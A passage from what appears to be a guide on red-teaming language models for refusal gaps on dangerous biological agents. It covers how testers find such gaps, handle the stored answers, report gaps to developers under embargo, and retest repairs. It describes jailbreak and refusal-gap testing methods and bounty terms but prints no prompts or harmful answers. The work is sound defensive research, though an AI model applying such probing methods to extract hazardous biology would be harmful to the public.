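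As a reasonable compromise, the tester can encrypt the answers, divide the key between two people so that neither can read them alone, and set a date for destroying the key. A sensible date would be some months after the developer confirms a repair, which leaves time for disputes. Encryption protects the stored answers if someone steals a laptop, but not during scoring, when people or programs have to read them.

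Copies can also exist outside the archive. The company that hosts the tested model may keep a record of the conversation. BioTIER's three automated judges were models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and using a hosted judge means sending dangerous output from one company's model to another company. A judge that runs on the tester's own computer avoids this, though it may make more mistakes.

The table that lists each agent with its results needs separate protection, because it is short, easy to copy and useful even without the models' answers. BioTIER records which agent each prompt concerns, and anyone who matched that record to the results could rank the agents by how often models answered. A team can replace the agents' names with random codes, such as "agent 17", and let one person hold the key, so that whoever does the statistics sees only the codes. The specialists who read the answers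 will still recognise the agents.

Using codes in place of names also makes it harder for the team to catch its own mistakes. An analyst who sees only codes cannot notice that agents 17 and 23 are the same toxin under two names, or that agent 17 is harmless in practice. At least one specialist who did not choose the agents should therefore check the full table before anyone relies on it.

### Watching for a threat without naming it

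Sometimes the test question itself would reveal the threat to the model's provider or anyone else who saw the prompt. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab and a co-founder of SecureBio, has worked on this problem and argues that society should delay identifying new biological threats until defences are ready. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) called predicting pandemic viruses a greater immediate security risk than anything else in the life sciences. No first-hand source has been found for "shield of ignorance" as his name for this principle, so the testimony is safer to cite.

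*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested whether a language model could reveal a threat that was not yet public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Esvelt had co-written a 299-page technical report on the dangers of a hypothetical kind of organism. He ran the test before the report came out in December 2024, so the models could not have learned its conclusions in training.

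Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released the organism. Ten used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two used web search alone. Language models graded the answers against a marking scheme based on the report. The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the other group 43.5, while an old magazine article on a related subject scored 36. The comparison group had only two people, so the difference means little, but the model clearly did not lead these biologists to the threat.

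Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, scored 5 under the same treatment. From this he proposed four stages:

1. The model cannot reason correctly about the threat, even when someone who knows it guides the conversation.
2. The model can do so with that guidance.
3. The model can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know it.
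4. The model can reveal the threat to someone with no relevant skill.

Esvelt placed Haiku at stage 1 and Sonnet at stage 2. If models pass through the stages in order, someone who privately knows of a threat can test each new model and get a warning before one reaches stage 3. But he acknowledges that a model might skip a stage, that other threats might behave differently, and that he could not be sure his questions contained no hints. The study is best read as an illustration of how such a warning might work, and because both models date from 2024, it does not establish what current models could reveal.

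The difference between 28.5 and 80 also illustrates that the specialists who write refusal tests know what to ask, while an attacker might not. Publishing an agent's name would make some attackers better informed, and the specialists' questions would then be closer to what those attackers would ask.

Testing every new model in this way would require many trusted experts and secure places for them to work, so Esvelt proposes automating the search. "Prompter" models would explore a very wide range of conversations about creative misuse, without needing information about the threat. A leading biologist would train a "spotter" model to recognise one privately known threat, and the spotter would read the transcripts in a secure setting. If it recognised the threat, it would alert that biologist, who could then assess the tested model's stage and help arrange safeguards.

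This system is attractive because the people running the test would not have to learn the secret. A similar system could look for answers about lesser-known agents, with a specialist training the spotter so that no shortlist circulated among the testers. But Esvelt proposed the system without building or testing it. The spotter would contain the secret, so anyone who stole the spotter might be able to extract it. An outsider who could submit transcripts and see which ones raised an alarm might also find the threat by trial and error. A lack of alarms would be reassuring only if the prompters had asked about the relevant topics, which would be difficult to check without revealing those topics.

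### What published sources can justify

Testers often defend refusal tests by saying that every prompt comes from a published source. Wintermute and colleagues cited a published work for each of their routine tasks, and noted that a model which refuses one is stricter than the journals are. Using only published sources is a good rule for writing prompts because it stops a tester who wants a difficult question from accidentally inventing a dangerous method.

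However, the rule does not limit the answers. A prompt taken entirely from a textbook can produce the kind of easy, step-by-step explanation that *No More, No Less* (2026) treats as the main risk of dangerous information in language models.

A test that uses only published material can still produce new information. Suppose a tester takes 40 agents from a public list, asks published questions about each, and ranks the agents in a table by how often a model answered. The names and questions were already public, but the ranking is new. If three agents stand out at the top, a reader who would have had 40 candidates to try now has three. Removing the results from the table would make it harmless again, but would also remove the information the study was designed to produce.

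The horsepox case supports treating this kind of sorting as a hazard. According to MIT News, biologists reconstructed the virus, which is harmless to people, from synthetic DNA in 2016, and publication of the method raised fears that someone could use it to engineer a pandemic. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, also objected to the media coverage, which spelled out what the published methods implied and so spread true information that someone might use to cause harm. His argument is about risk and does not show that anyone acted on the coverage.

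In a 2022 paper for GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, Esvelt also warned that one person with a list of pandemic-capable viruses could start several pandemics at once. He meant viruses that nobody had yet identified as capable of causing a pandemic. A refusal table would reveal much less, because specialists already know that the agents in it are dangerous. The published-sources defence is therefore sound for the prompts, but a team still needs a separate reason for releasing the sorted results.

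### The plan made before testing

A team with a striking result has a reason to publish it. Esvelt told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that controversy helps scientists get papers into the leading journals, and that this rewards them for identifying pandemic-capable viruses. Safety researchers may face a similar temptation, since a paper that names an agent is more striking than one that identifies it only by a code. Writing a plan before the first query makes it harder for the team to change the rules to suit the result.

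The plan should link particular results to particular actions, because general principles can justify almost anything. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its finding creates an attention hazard, but argues that concealing it would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back safeguards. That is a fair argument for publishing a general finding that names no agent, but someone could make it for any alarming result. DeLeeuw's rule was to publish behaviour that ordinary testing would reveal, and to recommend coordinated disclosure (telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing at an agreed time) for any newly discovered way of exploiting a model. Ordinary testing would also reveal a refusal gap, so that rule alone could permit a team to publish the agent's name at once.

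A plan for a small test of listed agents might look like this, with an invented threshold:

| Result | Who hears first | What the team publishes | What happens to the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent's refusal rate is 30 points below that of comparable agents | The developers | Overall refusal rates and the method | The team finishes the test |
| One hosted model has a gap of at least 30 points | That model's developer | Nothing about the gap before the agreed date, and no agent's name | The team repeats the test once, then stops asking about that agent |
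| Several models have the same gap | All the affected developers | Nothing about the gap until the developers have replied, and no agent's name | The team stops asking about that agent |
| An answer contains dangerous detail that a specialist cannot find in print | The developer, the same day | Nothing about the answer | The team stops all testing and locks the archive |

The plan should list a contact at each developer and identify who can stop the work. It should also cover open-weight models, for which the prospect of a fix may not justify further testing.

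The limit on repeated questions is important because a tester who finds a gap naturally wants to know how far it extends, and each further question makes the results more useful to an attacker. Marshall and colleagues suggest expanding a weak theme into a fuller set of tests. That makes sense for a developer repairing a model, but an outside team can often stop once it has enough evidence for the developer to reproduce the gap.

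When a result does not fit the plan, the team should pause, record what it decides to do next and why, and have someone outside the project review that record before anyone asks the model anything else. Otherwise, the people most excited by an unexpected answer will also decide whether to look for more.

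## Reporting the gap to developers before publication

When a test finds a refusal gap, researchers should tell the developers first, because the developers can close it and need details that should not be shared more widely. Software security has had a routine for such reports since the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University began hosting the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The centre takes in reports of flaws, passes them to the affected companies and arranges when the details will be published. According to Aspen Digital, before the centre existed, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, vendors occasionally denied them outright, and users suffered the consequences.

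Adapted to a refusal gap, the routine has seven steps:

1. Confirm the gap on repeat runs.
2. List every developer whose models have it.
3. Find a channel that accepts such reports.
4. Send a minimal report by secure means.
5. Agree an embargo, the period during which neither side makes the gap public.
6. Retest the model after the repair.
7. Settle what each side may say.

The last step has to begin early, because some developers want a signed confidentiality agreement before they will read anything.

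### How a refusal gap differs from a software bug

A refusal gap comes from what the training examples covered and how the developer defined harmful content for the filter. To close it, the developer has to train the model further, change the filter, or both. A software bug, by contrast, usually sits in particular lines of code, which the vendor can rewrite and then test to see whether the bug is gone.

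Developers have used this difference to exclude such findings from their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In rules posted on the bounty platform Bugcrowd in 2024, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from the same year, gives a related reason for excluding jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

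That reasoning applies better to jailbreaks than to a plain refusal gap. Specialists can list the agents that are about as dangerous as C, and a developer can train a model on questions about them, whereas nobody can list every jailbreak. Even for jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute the pessimism, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have reported such flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers before release.

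A refusal gap is also more likely than a software bug to affect many companies at once, as BioTIER's weak theme did. Agent C's name remains hazardous even after developers close the gap, whereas a software company can normally publish a bug's details once its customers have installed the fix.

Finally, a developer may sincerely deny that anything needs fixing. It may well intend its model to answer questions about a toxin that appears in textbooks, whereas no vendor intends strangers to read its customers' data. The report therefore has to make the case that C is dangerous as well as show that the model answers questions about it.

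### Confirming the gap and listing the developers

A language model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Google sometimes could not reproduce a fault even from a well-written report with a clear video. Its staff could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the fault appeared only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a reviewer who tries a hundred times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the fault (0.99^100).

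A real refusal gap should be much easier to confirm. If a model answers a question 70% of the time, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is about 1 in 400. The tester should ask a few questions several times each, in fresh sessions, and report how often the model answered. The tester can leave out questions that the model answers only occasionally. A second run some days later helps avoid mistaking a temporary change in the model for a lasting gap. There is little reason to keep testing for weeks, since the gap stays open in the meantime.

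The tester then has to find out who else is affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. But if a developer's model already refuses such questions, telling that developer about C only gives the name to more people. Asking each leading model the same five questions is usually enough to decide whom to tell. The resulting table of which models answer needs the same protection as the original one.

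A developer can also help check whether other models have the same gap. When someone reported a cyber finding about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Every model it tried, including two from OpenAI, could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. An outside tester who cannot check every model could ask the first developer to run the same tasks on others, though the developer then learns about its rivals' weaknesses and has a reason to emphasize them.

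### Finding a channel that accepts the report

Many AI companies have no channel for reporting a finding like this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. Of these companies, 36% had no reporting channel, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel, and about half had a policy that mentioned AI.

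A policy that mentions AI may still exclude refusal gaps. Piao and colleagues found 11 mentions of jailbreaks, only 3 of which put them in scope. Harmful or insecure output, the category closest to a refusal gap, was in scope 10 times and out of scope 12 times. These numbers are small, and the data end in August 2025, before several of the programmes described below.

Eight vendors said they excluded reports because a finding had no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. Researchers can address the first objection with a specialist's account of the danger, the second by quoting the developer's own safety policy, and the third by reporting how often the model answered.

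OpenAI has two programmes that might seem suitable. One is a permanent private bounty for biology, which since July has paid $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many dangerous questions (OpenAI, 2026). The technique has to defeat a fixed challenge, which for GPT-5.5 meant getting answers to five set questions. Someone who has found a plain refusal gap has no technique to submit, and the set questions may not concern agent C. OpenAI can choose to give smaller awards for partial success.

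The other is a public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may accept other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A refusal gap might qualify if the report proposes a specific repair. OpenAI could still turn it down, because the rules also exclude jailbreaks that return information anyone can easily find with a search engine.

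OpenAI's bounty programme is an even worse fit for findings about chemical agents. The challenge in its 2025 GPT-5 bounty covered both biology and chemistry, but its 2026 announcements mention only biology. Many toxins come from living things and so fall under both subjects, so it is worth asking OpenAI whether the programme covers them.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has similar terms. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a fixed list of harmful biological questions, which only accepted participants can see. Here too, a model's failure to refuse questions about a single agent does not seem to qualify.

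Outside the bounty, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites people to email reports of safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns, with enough detail to replicate them. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the invitation in the rules of its security bounty but gave a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely. Anthropic does accept reports by email, but their concern about safety is reasonable. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. It is unclear whether those promises protect someone who reports a refusal gap.

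SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI bounty Google launched in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google directs people with content problems to the reporting functions inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those functions and found that the thumbs-down button gave them no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. A separate legal form included a warning that Google might take no action. Neither let them describe how they had obtained a response.

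A 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excludes harmful answers that are already available online. This exclusion would rule out most reports about lesser-known agents, since the literature on them is public.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but SpaceXAI gives an email address for model problems. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025 and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

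The best current terms for reporting a gap to a developer cover cyber jailbreaks, not dangerous agents. Anthropic has opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its conditions. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, but submissions are unpaid. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers about the same jailbreak.

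Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and biology programmes to outside pressure, noting that the American government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities within days of its launch. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence of Anthropic's reasons. Biology may also need more secrecy, because a toxin stays dangerous after the gap is repaired. That would justify keeping agent C's name confidential permanently, but not a ban on telling a second developer or on saying after a repair that a gap had existed.

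For now, a tester with a biological or chemical finding will often need a personal contact at the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people on the relevant teams directly to get attention. A tester without such contacts can ask an established biosecurity organisation for an introduction.

### Writing a report that a developer can act on

The first message should contain nothing dangerous, because contractors may have access to a general mailbox, and a bounty platform is a separate company whose staff may be able to read submissions. The tester can state that a named model answers a class of dangerous biological questions but refuses comparable ones, and ask who is authorised to receive the details and how to send them. Once a named person has replied, the tester can send an encrypted file and give the password by telephone.

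The file needs to contain:

- the exact model, the dates, the settings, and whether the tester used the public app or the interface for programmers
- the agent, with a specialist's short explanation, based on published sources, of why it is as dangerous as agents the model refuses to discuss
- a few questions, with the share of tries on which the model answered each one, and the same figures for one or two well-known agents
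- some harmless questions about the agent that the model should continue to answer
- how many other developers have the same gap, and whether the tester has told them
- what the tester intends to publish, and when

Most of this matches what Anthropic asks for in reports of ordinary software flaws, including steps to reproduce the problem, suggested remedies and any plans for publication. A report of a refusal gap also needs the comparison agents, to show the developer that the model treats similar dangers differently, and the harmless questions, to check whether a fix makes the model refuse too much.

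The file can usually omit the model's answers, because the developer can regenerate them from the questions, or find the original conversations in its records if the tester supplies their reference numbers. The file should also omit the tester's full shortlist of agents, unless the developer needs it to fix the gap.

The developer will then grade the finding. No public scale exists for refusal gaps, but Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks shows how one might work. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. If the first score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational.

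Such a scale would give odd results for a refusal gap in biology. A gap at one agent would score low for breadth but high for ease, at least in terms of skill with language models, because anyone can ask a direct question. The most serious problem is the comparison to existing tools, which for Anthropic include other widely available models. If five developers' models all answer questions about C, each developer can correctly say that its own model adds nothing to what the other four provide, so all five would grade the gap as harmless and leave it open. A tester who finds a shared gap should point this out in the report and ask the developers to judge it as if they were all going to repair it.

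Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate the severity. They want each developer to publish its grading rules, drawing on standards such as BioTIER, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Published rules would also help testers decide whether a finding is worth sending.

### Agreeing an embargo

Software researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed number of days, then publish whether or not a fix is ready. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets such deadlines for flaws that Anthropic's tools find in other people's software. The limit is 90 days for reports made before January 2027. For later reports, it will normally be 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 for the rest, or until a fix comes out if that is sooner.

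A vendor that is making progress can ask to extend the deadline by 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target falls to 7 days. If a vendor has not replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and the original deadline still applies. Once a fix is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

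None of this applies to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. Its biology bounty gives participants no date after which they may discuss their findings publicly. The danger of the subject explains part of the difference, but since Anthropic sets deadlines for others, it should be able to accept one for the non-dangerous part of a biological finding.

Deadlines are meant to stop vendors from putting off repairs indefinitely, but publication may help attackers. Four employees of the cable company Comcast claim in an Aspen Digital essay that shared disclosure rules accelerated progress in security. Anthropic notes the security community's long-held view that public reports help defenders more than attackers, but acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an attack from a public report or from the fix itself. Neither source measures how many attacks follow publication or how much time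 a deadline saves, so neither supplies the number of months saved that the harm calculation needs.

Even good measurements of software disclosure would apply only partly to language models. Publishing a software flaw alerts millions of users to install the fix, but when a developer fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once and has nothing to install.

Unlike a software researcher, who can threaten to publish the details if a deadline passes, a tester who has concluded that naming C would do more harm than good cannot credibly threaten to name it. The tester can still announce that a developer received a report of a refusal gap in a dangerous area of biology and did not close the gap by the agreed date. If many models have the same gap, naming one of them adds little risk, and the developer has a strong reason to avoid the announcement. The announcement needs more caution if the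 model is one of the few highly capable ones with the gap.

Nobody has tested an embargo length for refusal gaps. An embargo of 45 days, with a possible 14-day extension, seems reasonable for a hosted model whose developer can fix the gap by changing a filter. A repair that requires new training may take 90 days. If several developers share the gap, the embargo should end on the same day for all of them, and no later than a fixed date, so that the slowest cannot delay the rest. Signs that attackers are already using the gap justify shortening the repair period and alerting the other developers immediately, but not publishing the agent's name.

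### The example of DNA-screening tools

The closest existing arrangement for a shared biological flaw covers the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, brings together a wide range of interested parties and maintains a common definition of a "sequence of concern". Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the most commonly studied flaws tend to appear in several tools at once, and trace them to changes in biological understanding and problems in how public databases are maintained.

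Refusal gaps in different developers' models may have similar causes, since developers can draw on the same public lists and scientific literature when deciding what a model should refuse.

The consortium's members have already responded together to several possible flaws, including those raised by a study led by Microsoft and another led by Ben-Gurion University. They now have data-sharing agreements based on standard cybersecurity disclosure practice. They are also setting up a permanent working group where the teams that test the tools can coordinate with the people who maintain them.

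Model developers could work in this order too. They would first agree on which agents count as comparably dangerous, so that they do not have to argue about whether C matters when a report arrives. They would then sign agreements on who may receive sensitive findings and for how long, before any particular finding puts one of them under pressure. With a permanent group in place, a tester could make one report that reaches every affected developer at the same time.

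The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. However, the agreement does not cover developers outside the forum, whose models may have the same gap.

### Retesting the repair

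A developer can respond to a report about C most quickly by making the model refuse whenever C's name appears. The keyword experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* suggests that this could block harmless questions about C and leave the rest of the gap open. No published account appears to follow a real refusal gap through to its repair, so we don't know how often developers fix gaps one name at a time.

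A tester can detect such a repair by leaving one agent out of the initial report. For example, if the gap covers agents C, D and E, the tester reports C and D, tells the developer that the retest will include one comparable agent, and names E only after the repair. The invented figures below show the percentage of questions that the model answers.

| Questions | Before the repair | After a repair by name | After a broader repair |
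|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, about C | 88 | 4 | 5 |
| Dangerous, about E, which the tester held back | 85 | 83 | 12 |
| Harmless, about C | 97 | 41 | 93 |

If the tester had repeated only the dangerous questions about C, both repairs would have seemed to work. Testing the held-back agent shows whether a repair works beyond the reported names, and repeating the harmless questions shows how much it hinders ordinary users.

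If the tester withholds an agent, that part of the gap stays open longer because the developer doesn't know about it. The tester should therefore withhold an agent for only one retest, and should disclose it at the start if the model's answers about it are unusually dangerous. If the tester knows of only one agent, the developer can choose comparable ones itself and report how often the model answers questions about them, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's report.

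The retest should use the original questions and a few new ones of the same kind, since the developer may have trained the model on the originals. It also has to run on an account that is treated like any other user's. The developer may have restricted the tester's account after noticing many dangerous questions, and a refusal there would then not be evidence of a repair. A successful retest applies only to the version tested, because later versions can lose the repair.

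### Settling what each side may say

The bounties' confidentiality terms are broad. Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement.

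When models from different developers share a gap, the worst effect of such terms is that a tester who signs with one developer may lose the right to warn another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the position under both agreements legally unclear. It is safest to send the report to every affected developer before signing anything with any of them. If a developer insists on a signature first, the tester should ask for a written exception that covers other developers and public authorities.

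Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe the work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments, as well as other developers whose models have the same flaw. This would suit most reports of a refusal gap, because a careful author would not print the prompts or answers anyway. The author should add the agent's name to the confidential material and reserve the right to state when the developer received the report and what the retest found.

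The developer should also agree not to mention C in a release note or safety report, since that would create the attention hazard the tester worked to avoid. It should agree not to announce that it has closed the gap until the retest is complete. Each side can show the other its draft about a week before publication, to check for dangerous details and factual errors. Google, which describes its position as "we buy bugs, not silence", has offered to comment on researchers' drafts in this way.

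### Proposals for a central recipient

A single recipient could spare each tester from repeating this negotiation with every company. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the US Congress appoint a coordinator within the government. Developers and outside researchers would send the coordinator evidence that a model can do something dangerous, with some reporting compulsory and some voluntary. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies and companies able to respond, to give them as much time as possible before the information became public.

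Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would work more like software vulnerability disclosure. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade every report by the same rules, and notify all affected developers and the relevant authorities at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish figures on how often flaws appear in each model and how long repairs take.

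O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator could alert health agencies that C is dangerous, which matters even if no developer can fix the refusal gap. But they designed it for dangerous capabilities, and only briefly suggest that other worrying features of a model may be worth reporting. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also covers only American companies, law and government. The independent body is a better match for a missing refusal, and its common embargo would suit a gap that many models share. But because developers would help pay for it, it would need protection against pressure to grade their flaws leniently.

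Either body would also hold a collection of reports on unrepaired gaps, which would be more useful to an attacker than any single report. The body could reduce that risk by deleting the dangerous details once the developers had confirmed their repairs, and keeping only dates and grades for its statistics.

In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC has nearly four decades of experience with software, but before sending it the name of an agent, a tester should ask how it would store and share biological details. This precaution isn't needed for the first message, which doesn't name the agent.

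### When the procedure breaks down

The most common failure may be that a developer never replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability explains some of these cases, since a written record of a known risk could help people who sue the developer prove negligence. They present no evidence that this was why SpaceXAI did not reply, and an outsider could not tell whether the cause was fear of liability or an overworked safety team. Either way, the tester can treat an automated reply as no reply, try another contact, and go to an outside coordinator after about 15 days, as Anthropic does with unresponsive software vendors. The other developers should not have to wait for the one that hasn't replied. When the embargo ends, the tester can report that the developer did not reply, without naming the agent.

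Demands for permanent silence also do harm, because researchers who reject them may report nothing, and some publish the flaw at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this can happen when vendors make legal threats or break commitments, citing an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public. A tester who refuses to sign such an agreement can still email the report to the developer and set a reasonable publication date. The developer's behaviour may justify publishing the history of the exchange, but it does not make it safer to name C.

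A fix can also block too much. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cyber requests because they resemble dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A similar margin around C would block some harmless questions from toxicologists, poison centres and anyone developing a treatment. If the agent is little known, there may be few such people, and a developer could easily miss their complaints. The tester can use the harmless questions from the test to show the developer what the fix wrongly blocks, and can suggest giving verified scientists wider access while the developer narrows the block. If that takes time, blocking too much for a while is usually more acceptable than leaving the gap open, provided that the developer commits to a date for reviewing the block.

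Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a developer can only change the next release. The report is still worth sending before the next model finishes training, and the embargo should follow the release schedule, with a final date in case the schedule slips. Companies that offer the old model as an online service can add their own filters, so the tester or the developer should warn the largest of them privately. People who run the model on their own computers won't have those filters, so the end of the embargo is no reason to publish the agent's name.

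## Choosing which details to print

Before a paper on a refusal gap is published, the affected developers should already have the agent's name, the questions and the results. The paper therefore doesn't need to include everything they need to fix the gap. It can describe the gap with anything from a single percentage to a full transcript, and the choice affects what developers, scientists and attackers learn.

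### From an overall rate to a full answer

In a hypothetical study, a tester asks one model 400 dangerous questions: 150 about viruses, 150 about bacteria and 100 about toxins. The model refuses 355 of them, or 89%. It refuses 94% of the virus questions, 96% of the bacteria questions and 70% of the toxin questions. The tester also sorts the toxin questions into themes, and the model refuses only 2 of the 20 questions in theme T-3. Ten of those 20 are about agent C, and the model answers all ten.

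The author could stop at any of six levels of detail:

| What the author prints | What a developer gains | What a scientific reader gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate (89% refused) | A comparison with other models | A figure to compare with later tests | A hint about which models answer most freely |
| Rate by broad category (70% for toxins) | A reason to examine toxins | Evidence that protection is uneven | A broad area to try |
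| Rate for a code-named theme (10% for T-3) | A reason to ask the tester what T-3 is | The size of the gap, and evidence that it is concentrated | Knowledge that a large gap exists somewhere |
| Named agent (0% for C) | Nearly enough to reproduce the gap | A chance to dispute how dangerous C is | An agent to consider |
| The prompts | Exact reproduction | A check that the questions were fair and dangerous | Ready-made wording |
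| The answers | Little, since the developer can regenerate them | A chance for specialists to judge their accuracy | The dangerous information itself |

An overall rate can hide the gap. A score of 89% looks good, but it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If the tester had asked 5 questions in theme T-3 instead of 20, the same model would have scored about 92%. An author who prints only an overall rate should at least say how many questions fell into each broad category.

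The code-named theme tells scientific readers that the model's refusals fail badly in one area, and by how much, which is most of what they need for a general conclusion. Replacing the code with C's name would let them dispute whether C is dangerous, but it would also create the attention hazard. For a gap involving lesser-known agents, printing only the code is therefore sensible unless the author knows of defenders whom a private message would not reach.

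This assumes the theme is broad. If T-3 contained only agent C, describing the theme would reveal as much as naming the agent. The author would then do better to report the overall rate for toxins and say that the refusals were unevenly spread.

Readers often want to see at least one question, because "dangerous question" can mean anything from a textbook fact to a request for instructions. An author can meet that need without revealing which agents the models fail to refuse. DeLeeuw's preprint prints paraphrases that illustrate each class of prompt. An author could also blank out the agent's name in a real question, but the rest of the question may still identify it, for example by mentioning the animal it infects or the organism that makes it. It is safer to print a question about a famous agent that every tested model refused to answer, since this shows how difficult and specific the questions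 were without pointing to an agent the models miss.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, proposed rules for these choices in March 2025. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of what models know about biology and whether they could help someone misuse it. It sorts the resulting information into three tiers and recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

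- **Public disclosure** covers the research question, the general field, the broad method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a benchmark, it also includes one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.
- **Disclosure among trusted networks** covers detailed methods, detailed analysis of the results and full descriptions of how an attack might happen. The recipients are government agencies, trusted researchers, other model developers, important suppliers and organisations that help these groups share information.
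- **Private disclosure** covers specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Only people who need the information for a decision receive it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

The Forum's brief would put a refusal gap in the private tier, because its example of a vulnerability is a model's tendency to produce hazardous information. Even a statement that some model can be exploited, without identifying the model or the method, goes only to trusted networks. Marshall and colleagues disclosed more, telling the public that most of the 52 models they named were weak on the same theme.

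Their choice seems better when many models share a gap. A public statement reaches small developers and companies that buy access to models, whom a trusted network is likely to miss. The Forum also represents the companies whose weaknesses would stay private under its rules. An outside researcher therefore has reason to treat the rules as advice from an interested party, though they may still be right, and the brief presents them as preliminary.

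When several models have the same gap, the private tier should also include every affected developer. The brief lists "other AI model developers" among the trusted networks, which receive less detail than the private tier. But if five developers' models answer questions about agent C, each developer is responsible for its own safeguards and needs the full details.

Under the Forum's rules, a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for reporting that a hosted model once had a gap, but waiting doesn't make it any safer to print C's name or to reveal a gap in an open-weight model.

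### When the right tier depends on the result

The Forum marks 8 of its 18 kinds of information as dependent on the result. For example, the names of the tested models are normally public because other researchers need them to interpret or repeat the work. But if one model turns out to have a serious weakness, its name may have to move to a more private tier.

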